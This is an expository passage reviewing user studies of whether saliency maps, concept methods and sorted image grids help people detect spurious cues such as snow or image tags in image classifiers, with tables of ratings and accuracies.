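Pixel measurements can't show whether a person would notice the problem, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious cue. The table shows the median ratings.

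| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, not warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2. The researchers conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. But people without a warning who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed model a 3, compared with 4 from those who saw no explanation, a statistically significant difference. The SmoothGrad group still gave the sound model a 4, so the maps had not simply made them suspicious of models in general. People shown influential training images gave both models a 3.

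A one-point change in a median is small, and people who had been warned but saw no explanation rated the flawed model above the sound one. Of the 200 participants, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject, so experienced auditors might do better.

Asking people whether a model is fit for use may be a poor way to test whether they noticed its shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so a rating of 3 or 4 doesn't prove that someone missed the cue. Ratings of the maps themselves have the same weakness. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. A clear map could earn high ratings on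 both questions without helping anyone find a shortcut.

### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known evidence that maps help people comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. Adebayo and colleagues cite it as a case in which LIME showed that a network relied on snow to recognise wolves, a flaw that Ribeiro and colleagues had built in on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

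They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same ten images with LIME maps, and answered again.

| Response | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
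| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, since 13 more students named the cue after seeing them. But 12 had already named it from the pictures alone, and the two mistakes were strong hints. Everyone saw the images without maps first, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The students also never judged a classifier without the shortcut, so the experiment can't show how often maps would have led them to suspect snow wrongly.

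*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with better controls and 242 people. Each person saw only one kind of map. After studying examples with maps, participants predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs without them. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so participants could not rely on recognising the animal. One group saw maps computed without the classifier, to check whether any coloured picture would help.

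| Map shown during training | Correct predictions after three rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% |
| Gradient × input | 67.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% |
| Gradient | 73.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% |

Over all three rounds, only Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map. This is good evidence that maps can help people learn about a shortcut. But snow is an easy case, because everyone knows what it is and it fills the background, so even Grad-CAM's coarse grid can show it.

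In another experiment, Colin and colleagues asked 241 people to predict when an ImageNet network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. None of the maps helped. The researchers attribute this to the maps showing which parts of an image a network uses, but not what it responds to in those parts. The two species differ subtly in the same places, so a highlighted ear explains little. They also found that a method's score on a deletion test did not predict how useful people would find its maps.

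### Looking at sorted images instead

People may not need attribution maps to notice some shortcuts. Sixt and colleagues tested a simple alternative, a grid of 50 images sorted into five columns by the model's output, from "very certain" of one class to "very certain" of the other. The images showed two kinds of abstract animal that differed in the position of their legs. The researchers had planted weaker cues in the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks.

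In a study of 240 people, the grid worked better than a concept-based method and about as well as counterfactual images, which are pictures altered to change the model's answer. Counterfactuals helped people judge some features more accurately. The study didn't include attribution maps, which would have had an inherent problem with this task because an animal's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

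An earlier pilot with the same kind of images, *Two4Two* (2021), measured how often people who saw no maps missed planted cues or suspected irrelevant features. Of 30 participants, 57% missed a planted colour cue and 53% missed a planted rotation cue, while 10% and 17% wrongly suspected two irrelevant features. A method for finding unsuspected shortcuts should at least beat these error rates on the same images, but most studies of maps don't include such a comparison.

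Software can also propose the cues to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that lists several possible biases of a classifier, such as a preference for white dogs, then runs experiments on the classifier and revises the list according to the results. The search therefore includes an intervention test, but it can find only cues that the program proposes and can vary in an image.

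### From planted cues to natural ones

The planted cues in these experiments were mostly stronger than natural ones. The MGH tag was on every image of one class, while the copyright tag was on only a fifth of the horse photographs. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a known natural shortcut, the water jet that often appears in photographs of fireboats but not of lifeboats. A classifier trained on the ordinary photographs was already 99.6% to 100% accurate on held-out images, including fireboats without a jet, so there was nothing to repair. To make the classifier depend on the jet, the researchers had to remove fireboats without jets and lifeboats with them from the training set.

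Natural cues can also be more spread out than a tag or a stripe. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays, and every model trained on the PadChest collection still did better than chance. The remaining information may not have a clear outline for a map to highlight. Of the planted cues, blur is the most similar to this, and the maps detected it worst.

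A method's failures on planted cues predict how it will do on natural cues better than its successes do. A method that misses a strong blur on every image of a class is unlikely to find a fainter one on a few images, but a method that finds a large tag on every image may still miss a small tag that appears on only a fifth of them. False alarms at sharp-edged objects probably also occur with natural cues, because real tags and rulers have the same edges as planted ones.

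The exact rates from these experiments don't carry over to natural image collections, partly because they depend on how common real shortcuts are. Suppose a method highlights 80% of the cues that a model relies on and 30% of those that it ignores. In an experiment with 50 cues of each kind, it highlights 40 that the model relies on and 15 that it ignores, so 73% of the highlighted cues are real shortcuts. If a natural collection has 10 real shortcuts among 100 suspicious features, the same method highlights 8 real shortcuts and 27 features that the model ignores, so only 23% of the highlighted features are real shortcuts.

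*AttributionLab* (2023) argues that even fully artificial tests are useful because they let researchers find faults in a method before anyone depends on it. For a particular audit, Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models that are certain to use a known cue. The auditor should make the planted cue as small or faint as the feared one and equally common, and should include sound models to measure false alarms. Whoever inspects the maps shouldn't know which models are flawed. If the inspector finds the cue in all of ten flawed models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. With 30 models and no misses, that limit falls to about 10%.
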